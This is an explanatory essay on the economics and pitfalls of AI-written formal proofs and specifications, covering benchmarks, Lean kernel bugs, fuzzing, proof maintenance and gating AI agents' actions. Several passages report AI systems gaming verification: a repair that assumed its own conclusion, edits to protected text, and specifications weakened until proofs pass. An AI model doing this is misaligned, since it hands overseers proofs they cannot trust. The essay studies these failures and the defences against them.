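Tests are more useful for checking a specification than for replacing one. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the set of contest problems that Serbanuta and colleagues later used was built. After human experts reviewed each specification, the team turned the *postconditions*, the requirements on a program's output, into small programs and ran them on outputs known to be wrong. This exposed 60 postconditions that accepted a wrong answer. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, with −1 for both if the number is absent. The specification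 did not exclude other negative numbers, so it accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

AI can write tests for a project that has none, but they may be wrong. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) found that test suites written by language models accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, because the models added requirements that weren't in the task. The models were good at choosing inputs that reveal errors, but bad at computing the correct outputs. When the researchers took the outputs from a trusted reference program instead, the suites still caught 94% of wrong programs, though this fix requires already having a correct program.

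A published standard is a better source, because its authors have already argued over what the software should do. De Moura describes an experiment in which Claude converted the compression library zlib to Lean with minimal human guidance. The format has a published standard and the library has a test suite, so Claude could write a readable version, run the existing tests on it and then prove theorems about it. The main theorem is

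decompress(compress(x)) = x

for every x smaller than a gigabyte, at every compression level.

The equation is short and easy to agree on, but it would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged. Those functions would compress nothing and wouldn't produce files in the standard format. The theorem also covers only part of the software. *log who watches the watchers* reports that lean-zip, the resulting library, crashed on a 156-byte ZIP file. The file's header listed the size of the compressed data as several exabytes, and the library tried to allocate that much memory. No theorems covered the code that reads these headers. A standard for compressed data gives little guidance on how a program should handle a file with a false size in its header, and most software has no standard.

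De Moura also suggests using a slow program as the specification. A person and an AI write a simple version that is obviously correct, and the AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. Insertion sort could serve as the specification for mergesort:

for every list a, mergesort(a) = insertionsort(a).

Anyone who can program can write such a specification without learning a logical notation. Serbanuta and colleagues wrote a similar one for a function that reverses the digits of a whole number. Their specification is a short recursive function on numbers of unlimited size. The real code works with 32-bit numbers and has to handle overflow. The theorem is that both give the same answer, with 0 standing for results that don't fit in 32 bits.

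With this method, any bug in the slow program becomes a requirement on the fast one. The slow program also fixes details that its author may have wanted to leave open. If it sorts people by age, for example, it puts people of the same age in a particular order, and the proof would fail for a faster program that orders them differently, even though no user would mind. Writing a reference program for a kernel also takes a lot of work. seL4's Haskell prototype accounted for most of the two person-years spent on design.

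### How well AI drafts specifications

AI can also write the specification, working from an English description, the code, or both. Published success rates range from about 2% to 99%, largely because researchers judged the drafts differently.

*CLEVER* (2025), the benchmark of 161 problems that Sosso and colleagues audited, counted a draft as correct only if the model also proved it equivalent to a hidden specification written by a person. The best systems in the original evaluation managed this for 3 problems. *VERINA* (2025), a rival benchmark, objected that this method assumes the hidden specification is right. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 hidden specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. When drafts did not have to match the hidden specification, the three AI agents in the audit wrote valid specifications for between 87.0% and 98.8% of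 the problems. The top figure is probably generous, because the agents judged validity themselves and the researchers systematically inspected only the best agent's output.

Yang, Li and colleagues tried to avoid reference specifications by testing each draft on concrete cases. For each known correct output, a language model had to prove that the draft accepted it. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 28.05%. But when the best model in the study tried the same proofs on expert-written specifications, only 30.49% of those passed on all the correct outputs. The low score therefore reflects late-2025 models' weakness at writing proofs at least as much as their weakness at writing specifications.

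In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested specifications without needing proofs. They extended Verus to compile a specification into an ordinary program, which they ran on test cases from the contest site Codeforces. The cases included "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's solutions. Xie and colleagues also judged draft specifications mainly by running tests, but gave each model a single attempt. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used reported issues in real software instead of contest problems, and assessed the specifications with an adversarial audit.

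| Study | Material | Best result | Judged by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sosso and colleagues | 161 short functions | 98.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) | AI agents, with human inspection |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 581 contest problems | 77.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Tests and competitors' hacks |
| Xie and colleagues | 1,006 contest problems | 57.16% (GPT-5.5, one attempt) | Tests |
| *SWE-Proof* | 242 issues in real software | 31.0–49.2% (Claude Opus 4.8, depending on the verification tool) | Adversarial audit |

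The rates fall as the material gets closer to ordinary software. The material is the most likely cause, though the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. A contest problem comes with a careful statement that thousands of competitors have read, while a bug report may be two sentences from a user.

All these models have successors, and their scores can go out of date quickly, as scores on proofs did. When Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in May 2026, it proved 13.82% of their problems at the first attempt. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had proved them all. They used a different proof assistant and allowed many attempts, but Opus 5.5 also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs under the benchmark's own rules for Verus. Specification scores may have risen too, although models get less feedback on specifications. A model repairing a proof gets an error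 message from the checker, but it gets no comparable signal when a specification differs from what the user meant.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the ways a draft can go wrong with a function that searches a sorted list for the leftmost position of a number. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 the leftmost 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A specification has a *precondition*, which defines the valid inputs, as well as a postcondition. The mistakes have quite different consequences:

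- A postcondition that accepts any position holding a 20 is too weak. A program that returns 3 would meet it.
- A postcondition that makes no allowance for a missing number is too strict. Correct programs can't meet it, so the proof fails and somebody looks for the reason.
- A precondition that requires each number to be larger than the last is also too strict. It excludes the list above, so the theorem is true and easy to prove but doesn't cover valid inputs.
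- A precondition that fails to require a sorted list is too weak. A correct search program could fail on the extra inputs, which would again block the proof.

Trying to prove the theorem thus exposes two of these mistakes without extra work, but not the other two. The undetected mistakes make the theorem weaker than the user intended and easier to prove, so an AI system that keeps revising a specification until the proof succeeds will tend to make them.

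### Valid proofs of weak specifications

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers reproduced an earlier team's system for generating Python programs by way of Dafny, using Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had checked such things as termination but had proved no general statement about the output. The researchers blame the way people report results more than the model. The prompt they copied from the earlier work contained an example with no postcondition, and the model followed it.

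Their own system rejects any program whose postconditions never mention the separately written specification. The check takes under a hundredth of a second and catches empty theorems, but it can't detect a weak specification. For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list might require only that the answer not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would then pass. In two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of the programs the system verified still failed hidden tests.

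Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, examined 7,081 programs that older models had written with specifications and proofs, all accepted by Verus. They checked whether each specification was trivially true, ran it on test cases and compared it with a reference. Only 42.3% passed without a flag, but many flags meant only that Verus had failed to prove a specification equivalent to the reference, which doesn't show that the two differ. About 24% failed a test case or were provably trivial. Only 104 were provably trivial, so the usual fault was a missing requirement. For example, one function was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection, but its specification required only a list of the right length, which didn't have to come from the collection.

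Faulty code can also lead a model to write a wrong specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models an English requirement together with a C program that might or might not meet it. A good specification should have made the proof fail when the program was faulty, but faulty programs sometimes passed because the specification was too vague to reveal the fault or described what the program actually did. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve the problem. This seriously limits the use of models to generate specifications for existing software, where the code is often the only complete record of what the software is supposed to do.

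For larger systems, the specification may not describe the code. Tolmach and Klaus report a test in which Claude had to specify how etcd, a database spread over several computers, keeps its copies consistent. Claude returned more or less the textbook description of the algorithm etcd is based on. This passed every check but had little to do with etcd's actual code. In that benchmark, specifications written by leading AI models scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real system.

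They also retell an example from mathematics in which researchers gave a model the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the right answer is 45. The model translated the claim into Lean with x as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a provable theorem. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that a proof of a narrower property than the one requested passes every check but is worthless to the person who asked.

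### The price of a reviewed specification

These error rates don't make AI drafts useless, but they mean that somebody has to review them. Suppose an expert needs W to write a specification and R to review a draft, and a fraction q of drafts are right. If drafting costs almost nothing and the expert catches every bad draft and rewrites it, the average cost is

R + (1 − q)W.

If W is $70 (one hour), q is 78%, the best result from Agarwal and colleagues, and a review takes a quarter of an hour, a specification costs about $33. That is about half the previous price, while the price of proofs has fallen by a factor of a hundred or more. The review time is a guess and could be higher. Chen and colleagues observe that reviewers can challenge a wrong requirement because it is written in front of them, but they have to think of a missing one themselves, which is most of the work of writing the specification.

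Using another AI system as the reviewer would be much cheaper, but Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that their tests caught. If 22% of drafts are faulty and the judge passes 26% of those, then about 7% of the specifications it approves are wrong. Human reviewers miss faults too. Xie and colleagues tested about 1,000 problems that experts had already reviewed and found 60 faulty postconditions. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) therefore recommends fuzzing specifications as well as reviewing them. Running a draft on thousands of generated cases costs little and leaves the reviewer with fewer mistakes to find.

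The cost also grows more slowly than the number of functions in a program, because people need to review only the outermost specification. The middle layer of seL4, the executable specification, is 13,000 lines long, and users don't have to trust any of it. The theorem they rely on connects the C code with the 4,900 lines of the abstract specification, and an error in the executable specification would have either blocked the proof or done no harm. AI can therefore write these inner specifications with much less supervision. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes them for C programs when the final property to be proved is already fixed. Its specifications were strong enough to prove 604 of 811 such properties (74%) in real projects and competition tasks. That rate is no better than some in the table, but the failures are visible.

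The outermost specification can range from one line, as with zlib, to more than half the length of the code, as with seL4. The best case for AI-written proofs is therefore a program with a simple purpose and complicated workings, such as a compressor or a sorting function. Programs made up mostly of special rules, such as payroll software, are among the worst cases, because the specification would be about as long as the code and people would have to read the whole specification.

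### Letting AI choose what to prove

Another way to cut the cost is to let AI decide what to specify. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system from GitHub's research group that does this with almost no human labour. Its agents study a codebase, pick properties that seem worth proving, write them in Lean and prove them. On three real codebases, they produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot.

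This trade-off seems worthwhile for finding bugs. An agent that chooses an unimportant property wastes a little computation, and one that misunderstands the code raises a false alarm, which a programmer can dismiss by running the program. Nobody has to agree in advance on what the autopilot should do, because a programmer can usually recognise a bug on seeing it. The 16 fixes that Cherny reported took little effort for the same reason.

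It works less well for a customer who wants a guarantee, because the agents choose properties that they can state and prove, and these may not include the ones that matter most to the people flying the drone. A large number of theorems doesn't ensure that the important properties are covered. There can be a hundred theorems about easy functions and none about a dangerous one, as happened with lean-zip's file headers. To find out what the 1,200 theorems covered, a customer would have to read them. At five minutes each, that would take 100 hours, or about $7,000 of an expert's time, and the customer would still have to work out which theorems were missing.

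## Costs that remain after the proof is found: trusted parts and upkeep

Once AI writes the proofs, somebody still has to write the specification, check the unproved parts of the system, and keep the proof valid when the program or the tools change. The third premise holds only if the costs of checking and upkeep are small or fall as well.

### The parts nobody has proved

Nobody is going to read the 6.5 million lines of proof that DeepMind's agents wrote about Signal's code. AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026) concludes that such work is trustworthy only behind a checker that the agents can't edit. That checker belongs to the trusted base, and people have to examine the trusted base by other means:

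- The **proof checker** might accept an invalid proof.
- The **statement**, with the definitions it uses, might not mean what the client thinks.
- The **machine model** might describe the processor or the programming language wrongly.
- The **compiler** might translate the program incorrectly, and the **runtime**, the support code that handles jobs such as reserving memory, might have bugs.

A proof about machine code removes the need to trust the compiler. Leip adds that a complete model of a processor is smaller than a complete model of a source language, though x86 is harder to model than RISC-V.

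### A false proof that Lean accepted

The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda both accepted the proof, but it was invalid.

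*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited the way the kernel handles certain data types. A Lean user can define a type in terms of itself, such as a tree that holds a list of smaller trees. To check such a definition, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type. The kernel left out any part of the original definition that played no role in the data, so it never checked that part. An author could put a nonsensical expression there and derive a contradiction from it. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the bug made every statement provable, including the claim that a faulty program is correct.

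Lean's ordinary commands would have caught the bad definition, so the author had to write a program that passed it straight to the kernel. Some people suggested banning such programs, but de Moura replied that an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a short example and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later.

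Nanoda accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug, which the current version no longer had. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, took the episode as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. He compared using them to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

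De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, describes something close to a counterexample. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. They found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Nobody had used these mistakes in a published proof, so they aren't quite the case Paulson asked for, but a second checker would have stopped anyone who tried to use them.

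A second checker protects less well against someone looking for bugs than against accidents. If two checkers each miss one bad proof in a thousand, independently and at random, they will both miss the same bad proof one time in a million. But an attacker can look for a bug in each checker and combine the two in one proof. Kumar's proof contained an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and the old version of nanoda accepted. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

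AI makes these bugs easier to find. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find another kernel bug, which was fixed on July 22, according to release notes from Lean (2026). De Moura said of such incidents, "This is going to keep happening," as quoted in a security notice from Openwall (2026). But the Lean developer Joachim Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to.

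### What better checkers cost

Using several checkers now takes little effort. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a single command rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. It checks Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

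At that speed, checking the 13 million lines of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take about nine minutes. But de Moura warns that the current way of running outside checkers doesn't scale to proofs that large. His team is working on a more compact file format and on rechecking only what has changed.

Con-leche was also quick to build. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. Breitner started on July 30 with a different design, which he abandoned after a few weeks, and Lean was shipping con-leche by October 15. The effort to verify lean4lean has taken years. In this case, AI reduced the effort needed to build a trusted part as well as to write proofs. When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, people used con-leche to check it.

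Users of the checker con-leche must still trust Lean's official kernel, which checked con-leche's own proof. They must also trust Lean's compiler and runtime, because a bug in either could make con-leche misbehave. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The Lean and Rust compilers are unlikely to share the same bug.

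### Buzzard's four questions

A perfect checker would still accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if AI wrote it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
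4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The first question is usually the most expensive to answer because a person has to read the statement. Buzzard gives an example that resembles Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. An expert would notice this error in two lines of code. But the statement of Axiom's theorem on finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

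An expert who reads 100 lines of definitions an hour and charges $70 an hour would cost about $3,900 for 5,600 lines and about $18,000 for the 26,000 trusted lines in the Signal project. The reading speed is a guess, but at any speed the cost depends on the length of the definitions, not the proof, so cheaper proofs don't reduce it.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that Axiom proved it. If one of the groups had the wrong definition, the list of groups would probably be incomplete and the theorem false. This reasoning is less reliable for software, where many mistakes in a specification leave the theorem true but too weak. A better test for software is to reintroduce old bugs. When Chaudhuri and colleagues put two back into a copy of Signal's code, the system proved both altered versions insecure.

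Checking a finished proof takes computer time and memory. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory while checking Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Renting such a machine costs a few dollars an hour, which is trivial for a company but may discourage a casual reader.

Software can answer much of the third question. Lean's package site, Reservoir, documents a tool called Comparator, which takes the client's statement from one file, the proof from another, and a list of the axioms the proof may use. This lets the client be sure that the AI hasn't changed the theorem. But according to Lean (2026), the Collatz bug could get past Comparator too, so answering the fourth question still requires a second checker.

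Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions to 26 Lean files behind an AI-written website. In this small sample, it found no fault in the checkers, as six kernels accepted every file. However, AI agents that compared the files with the site's text found 13 places where the text overstated what the theorem proved, which the site then corrected.

Another problem is that a Lean proof may not follow the written proof it supposedly verifies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, and that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in a mathematical text. Such a mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to know whether the written argument works, but a software client usually has no written argument and needs only a correct statement with a valid proof of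 it.

### A bug underneath a verified program

Gopinathan had already shown what can go wrong in a runtime. His kirancodes.me post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how he tested lean-zip, the AI-written, verified compression library. He removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, the AI tester, wouldn't know the code had proofs and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105 million executions.

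The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. They did find the crash in its unproved file-header code, and a more serious bug in the Lean runtime, in the function that reserves memory for an array of bytes. To store n bytes, this function reserves 24 + n bytes, because it needs 24 for bookkeeping. A 64-bit computer can count only to 2⁶⁴ − 1 before starting again from 0. If a file header gives n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

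24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which the computer stores as 23. The program reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read an enormous amount of data into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and so potentially every compiled Lean program that read files.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes another bug outside the kernel. The company exploited Lean's low-level function for extracting part of a text to make Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked.

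The fuzzing cost little. Sixteen fuzzers running for 19 hours use about 300 processor-hours, or perhaps $15 of rented computing, plus the cost of running Claude. Gopinathan's result also helps every other Lean project, because they all use the same runtime. Processor models and proof checkers can be shared in the same way. In the earlier formula for labour per theorem, F/N + v, work on these shared parts counts toward the fixed labour F, while work on the statement counts toward v, which each project must do itself.

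In practice, people build the shared parts several times. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, from the verification company Galois, reports that there are dozens of incompatible models of the C language, computer memory and concurrency. A team that switches proof assistants may have to build and test a new model of the same processor. Galois wants the field to agree on shared models and thinks AI could help build them faster. Until then, N is the number of projects that use one particular set of tools, not the number of verified programs in the world.

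### Why small changes break proofs

A proof can fail after a change that doesn't affect what the program does. Suppose a programmer moves the body of a function f into a new function g, so that f now just calls g. If a proof begins by replacing f with its definition, this step now produces a call to g instead of the original calculation, and the next step fails.

In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) measured how often proofs break when code is reorganised without changing its behaviour. They made 458 altered versions of small Lean programs and had Lean confirm that each behaved like the original. When they moved all or part of a function's body into a new function, human-written proofs still worked only 4.3% of the time, compared with 13.3% to 26.8% for proofs from three specialised AI models. The human proofs weren't written to withstand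 changes, and the direct comparisons cover at most 25 short functions, so the results are weak evidence about whether AI writes sturdier proofs in general.

Most of the breaks needed only a small fix. Mandiga and Li tried changing one name in the proof for 139 of the failures, and this repaired 109 of them.

Changes to behaviour can invalidate more of the proof, especially in a program with shared data. If a program has m operations and k invariants, the proof must show that every operation preserves every invariant, which makes mk goals. With 80 invariants, as in seL4's executable specification, changing one operation can reopen 80 goals. Adding an invariant creates m new goals, and changing a data structure that every operation uses may affect all mk goals.

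New versions of the tools also break proofs. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files stopped compiling under newer releases of Lean, although nobody had edited them. One broke at version 4.33.0. Its owner could have stayed with an older version, but would then have missed the fix in version 4.34.0 for the bug that Trail of Bits found.

### Seventeen years of seL4 proofs

The seL4 kernel has kept changing since 2009, and people have had to extend its proofs each time. Proofcraft (2026), the company that now does much of this work, gives dates for two of the largest extensions.

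The seL4 kernel serves the same purpose on AArch64 as on other processors, but porting it still required new proofs. Proofcraft finished the proof of functional correctness in April 2024, integrity in April 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026, more than two years after the first proof. These dates don't show how many people worked on the proofs.

The other was a version called MCS, for systems such as cars in which critical and less critical tasks share a processor. It changed much of the kernel's code and how programs use it. Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof for RISC-V in June 2026, after what it calls "considerable effort". Until then, anyone who needed the MCS features had to use a kernel without that proof. Proofcraft still has to port the proof to 64-bit ARM.

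The proofs limited the kernel in smaller ways too. Until June 2026, customers who wanted proven information-flow security had to run groups of programs on a timetable that was compiled into the kernel and fixed for the system's lifetime. That month, Proofcraft delivered a more flexible scheduler together with its proof.

Proofcraft's announcements of these results don't mention AI. The AI experiments on seL4 by He and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues were separate from this work and used seL4's existing theorems as test material. People therefore seem to have still been doing the main upkeep of seL4, the best-known verified kernel, into 2026. Much of that work began before AI systems were good at proofs, so it isn't good evidence that AI couldn't do it.

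### How well AI repairs proofs

*CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) tested AI repair on twelve broken Isabelle proofs. Six had failed during real development, and the researchers made the other six by deleting working proofs. GPT-5.6 tried each repair three times under each of five conditions, for 180 runs.

| What the model could do | Valid repairs | Accepted by Isabelle but invalid | Tokens per valid repair |
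| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt, no error message | 22 of 36 | 0 | 12,000 |
| One attempt, with error message | 24 of 36 | 0 | 11,800 |
| Four attempts, error message from the start | 31 of 36 | 3 | 15,500 |
| Four attempts, error message after the first | 32 of 36 | 3 | 12,800 |
| Four attempts, editing only the proof | 29 of 36 | 0 | 18,800 |

Even if every token cost the $25 per million assumed earlier for OSS-Verify, the average valid repair would cost about 36 cents. But the proofs that had failed during real development were harder than the deleted ones. With four attempts, the model restored the deleted proofs every time but repaired the real failures in only 11 to 14 of 18 runs. It failed to repair one proof in all 15 runs.

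In six runs, Isabelle accepted a "repair" that had changed text the model was supposed to leave alone. In one, the model added the desired conclusion as an assumption, which made the theorem trivial. A program can prevent this by comparing the old and new files and rejecting any change outside the proof. It takes almost no resources to run, and the project has to specify the protected text only once.

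Patching a failed proof step often isn't enough. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) examined 89,634 steps that Lean had rejected during searches for new proofs, and a single repair attempt fixed only 6.2% of them. Repair worked mainly on superficial errors, while deeper ones needed a different approach to the proof. When a change to a program invalidates the idea behind its proof, it may be better to generate a new proof than to repair the old one.

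### When AI can simply write the proof again

Let a program have N proof goals, of which each change breaks a share b. If a new proof costs g and each change also takes h of expert labour, upkeep costs

bNg + h

per change. The expert labour includes revising the specification, reviewing the revision and dealing with any proof that the AI can't find.

Xu and colleagues count 70,000 goals for seL4. If a change broke 1% of them, new proofs would cost about $2,700 at $3.90 per goal, the price of their agent's successful proofs, compared with $15,000 at the original human rate of roughly $21 per goal. If the change also took an expert a week, at $2,800, using the agent would cut the total from about $17,800 to $5,500, or to about a third. More than half of the remaining cost would be expert labour.

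AI should reduce the cost of proof upkeep per change, but total upkeep could still rise. If AI also lets programmers make ten times as many changes, at $5,500 each, the total would be three times what it was before. Competitors without proofs could make the same changes without paying for proof upkeep.

Proofs about machine code are harder to maintain because a new compiler version can change the machine code even when the source code stays the same. Under the earlier assumptions, OSS-Verify's machine cost is between $190 and $19,000 per theorem. If a library had one theorem and monthly releases, proving it from scratch for each release would cost between $2,300 and $228,000 a year. Many companies would hardly notice the lower cost, but few volunteer projects could pay the higher one. Reusing most of the old proof would reduce the cost, so maintainers have a reason to care how proofs are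 structured even if nobody reads them.

Regeneration works best for no-crash theorems because their statements stay the same from one release to the next, so h is close to zero unless the AI gets stuck. If it gets stuck on an urgent security fix, the maintainers have to choose between delaying the fix and releasing it without a proof. Regeneration helps least with a change like seL4's MCS version, which alters what the kernel is supposed to do. Experts then have to revise the specification before a human or an AI can start on the new proof.

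## The cost of checking each AI action before it runs

A team can verify a program once and then run it as often as it likes. An AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, instead produces a stream of actions, such as paying an invoice, deleting a file or sending a command to a machine. If every action needs a certificate before it runs, the cost recurs each time and the agent has to wait. A three-minute wait is a serious problem for a robot arm in motion, though it hardly matters for a proof that will last until the next release.

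The wait depends on what the computer has to do. Proof search takes minutes. Zhao and colleagues needed 165 seconds per goal on average, and Yang and colleagues needed 15 minutes per task with their best model. Checking a short finished proof takes milliseconds. Rule evaluation, which checks whether an action's details satisfy a fixed condition, takes between a few microseconds and a few milliseconds.

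Suppose a company lets its agent pay invoices under $500. To check a $450 invoice, the computer only has to compare two numbers, and that comparison proves the payment obeys the rule. Proof search becomes useful when the action is itself a program. If the agent writes a script to delete old files, the company may want to know that the script can never delete anything outside one folder, whatever the files are called, and a single comparison can't prove that.

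### A fresh proof for every action

In the most demanding design, the agent proposes an action, and trusted software turns the action, the current situation and the safety policy into a proof goal. An AI prover then searches for a proof, and the action runs only after a proof checker confirms the proof.

Besides being slow, this design would leave many actions without a proof. Zhao and colleagues' agent proved 364 of 941 goals, a rate that would leave about 120 of every 200 actions unproved. Yang and colleagues' best result, 94%, would still leave 12 unproved. These figures may be too pessimistic, because goals about C and Rust programs are probably harder than most goals about an agent's actions. But whenever the search failed, the system would have to refuse the action or ask a person, even though a failed search doesn't show that the action is unsafe.

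The situation can also change while the prover searches for a proof. If it spends three minutes showing that a payment won't overdraw an account, another payment may have emptied the account by the time it finishes. It is better to prove in advance that the payment won't overdraw the account if the balance is at least $450 when the payment runs. The computer can then check the balance just before the payment.

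### Proof-carrying code

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) presents *proof-carrying code*, a design in which the program's producer finds a proof and attaches it to the program, so the receiver only has to check the proof.

The receiver first publishes a safety policy, which includes a precondition (what the receiver guarantees when it starts the program) and a procedure that turns any program into a proof goal. The producer runs the procedure on the finished machine code, proves the resulting goal and sends the code with the proof. The receiver runs the same procedure on the code that arrives and checks that the proof establishes the goal. If somebody has altered the code on the way, the goal usually changes and the check fails. If the check still passes, the altered code is also safe.

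Their small example is a table inside an operating system, where each entry has a tag and a number. A user's program may read both, but may change the number only if the tag isn't zero. The program's producer has to prove that every read and write follows these rules. One seven-instruction program tests the tag and adds 1 to the number if the tag isn't zero. The proof uses the fact that the program reaches the write instruction only after passing that test. The receiver took 1.4 milliseconds to check the proof.

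The main experiment used packet filters, short programs that examine each packet of incoming network traffic and decide whether to pass it to an application. The policy let a filter read the packet and use 16 bytes of scratch memory, and it banned loops. The times come from a 175 MHz computer.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
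| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP and address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| Packets for one TCP port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

Once the receiver has accepted the proof, the filter needs no safety checks while it runs. The saving pays for the checking time V after n packets, where

n = V / (time per packet with run-time checks − time per packet without them).

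For the last filter in the table, Necula and Lee compared proof-carrying code with three ways of making the code safe without a proof. After 1,200 packets, proof-carrying code had taken less total time than an interpreter that checks every step. It overtook a filter written in a safe programming language after 10,500 packets, and machine code with inserted memory checks after 28,000. Their network carried roughly 1,000 packets a second, so 28,000 packets took about 28 seconds.

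These break-even points leave out the 5 to 10 seconds that the producer's computer took to find each proof. If one party did both the search and the checking, and used the filter on a single machine, the filter would make up the time spent on both in one to two hours compared with the interpreter, and in one to two days compared with the inserted checks. Both periods are short for a filter that runs for years.

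An action that runs only once never reaches the break-even point. Proof-carrying code therefore suits an agent that writes a script and reuses it every day, but not one that makes a single unusual payment. It also suits a bank that receives instructions from thousands of customers' agents, because the bank pays only for the checking. Each customer's agent still has to wait for its own proof. Checking is quick only when proofs are short. At the speed con-leche checks Mathlib, it would take about half a minute to check a Lean proof as long as the average one in OSS-Verify.

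Necula and Lee called automatic proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to practical use of proof-carrying code. Their prover sometimes needed a programmer to supply a fact about arithmetic, and loops needed invariants. AI provers have since made proof generation considerably easier, so proof-carrying code may be more practical now than when Necula and Lee proposed it.

### Proving the gate once

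It is much cheaper to prove facts about the software that approves actions than to prove something about each action. Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what. A *permit* rule allows certain requests and a *forbid* rule blocks them. Cedar's decision is

allow a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how Amazon applies Cedar to AI agents. A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call that no rule permits. For example, one rule might permit refunds under $500 and another forbid refunds on orders more than 90 days old. When the agent requests a refund, the gateway passes the amount and the order date to Cedar, which returns a yes or no. If the rules would block a tool in every case, the gateway hides that tool from the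 agent.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers modeled Cedar in Lean and proved, among other things, that a matching forbid rule always overrides any permit rule, that Cedar denies any request no permit rule matches, and that it always reaches a decision. These theorems cover every possible request and every set of rules, so nobody has to prove anything when a request arrives. The model is 1,673 lines long, and the proofs take another 5,714 lines.

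However, the proofs cover only the model. Customers run a separate engine of about 15,700 lines of Rust, which the developers tested instead of proving correct. Every day they generate millions of requests and rules and compare the engine's answers with the model's. The proofs exposed 4 bugs and the testing exposed 21. Six of the 21 came from comparing the two programs' decisions to allow or deny requests, which is the part customers care about most.

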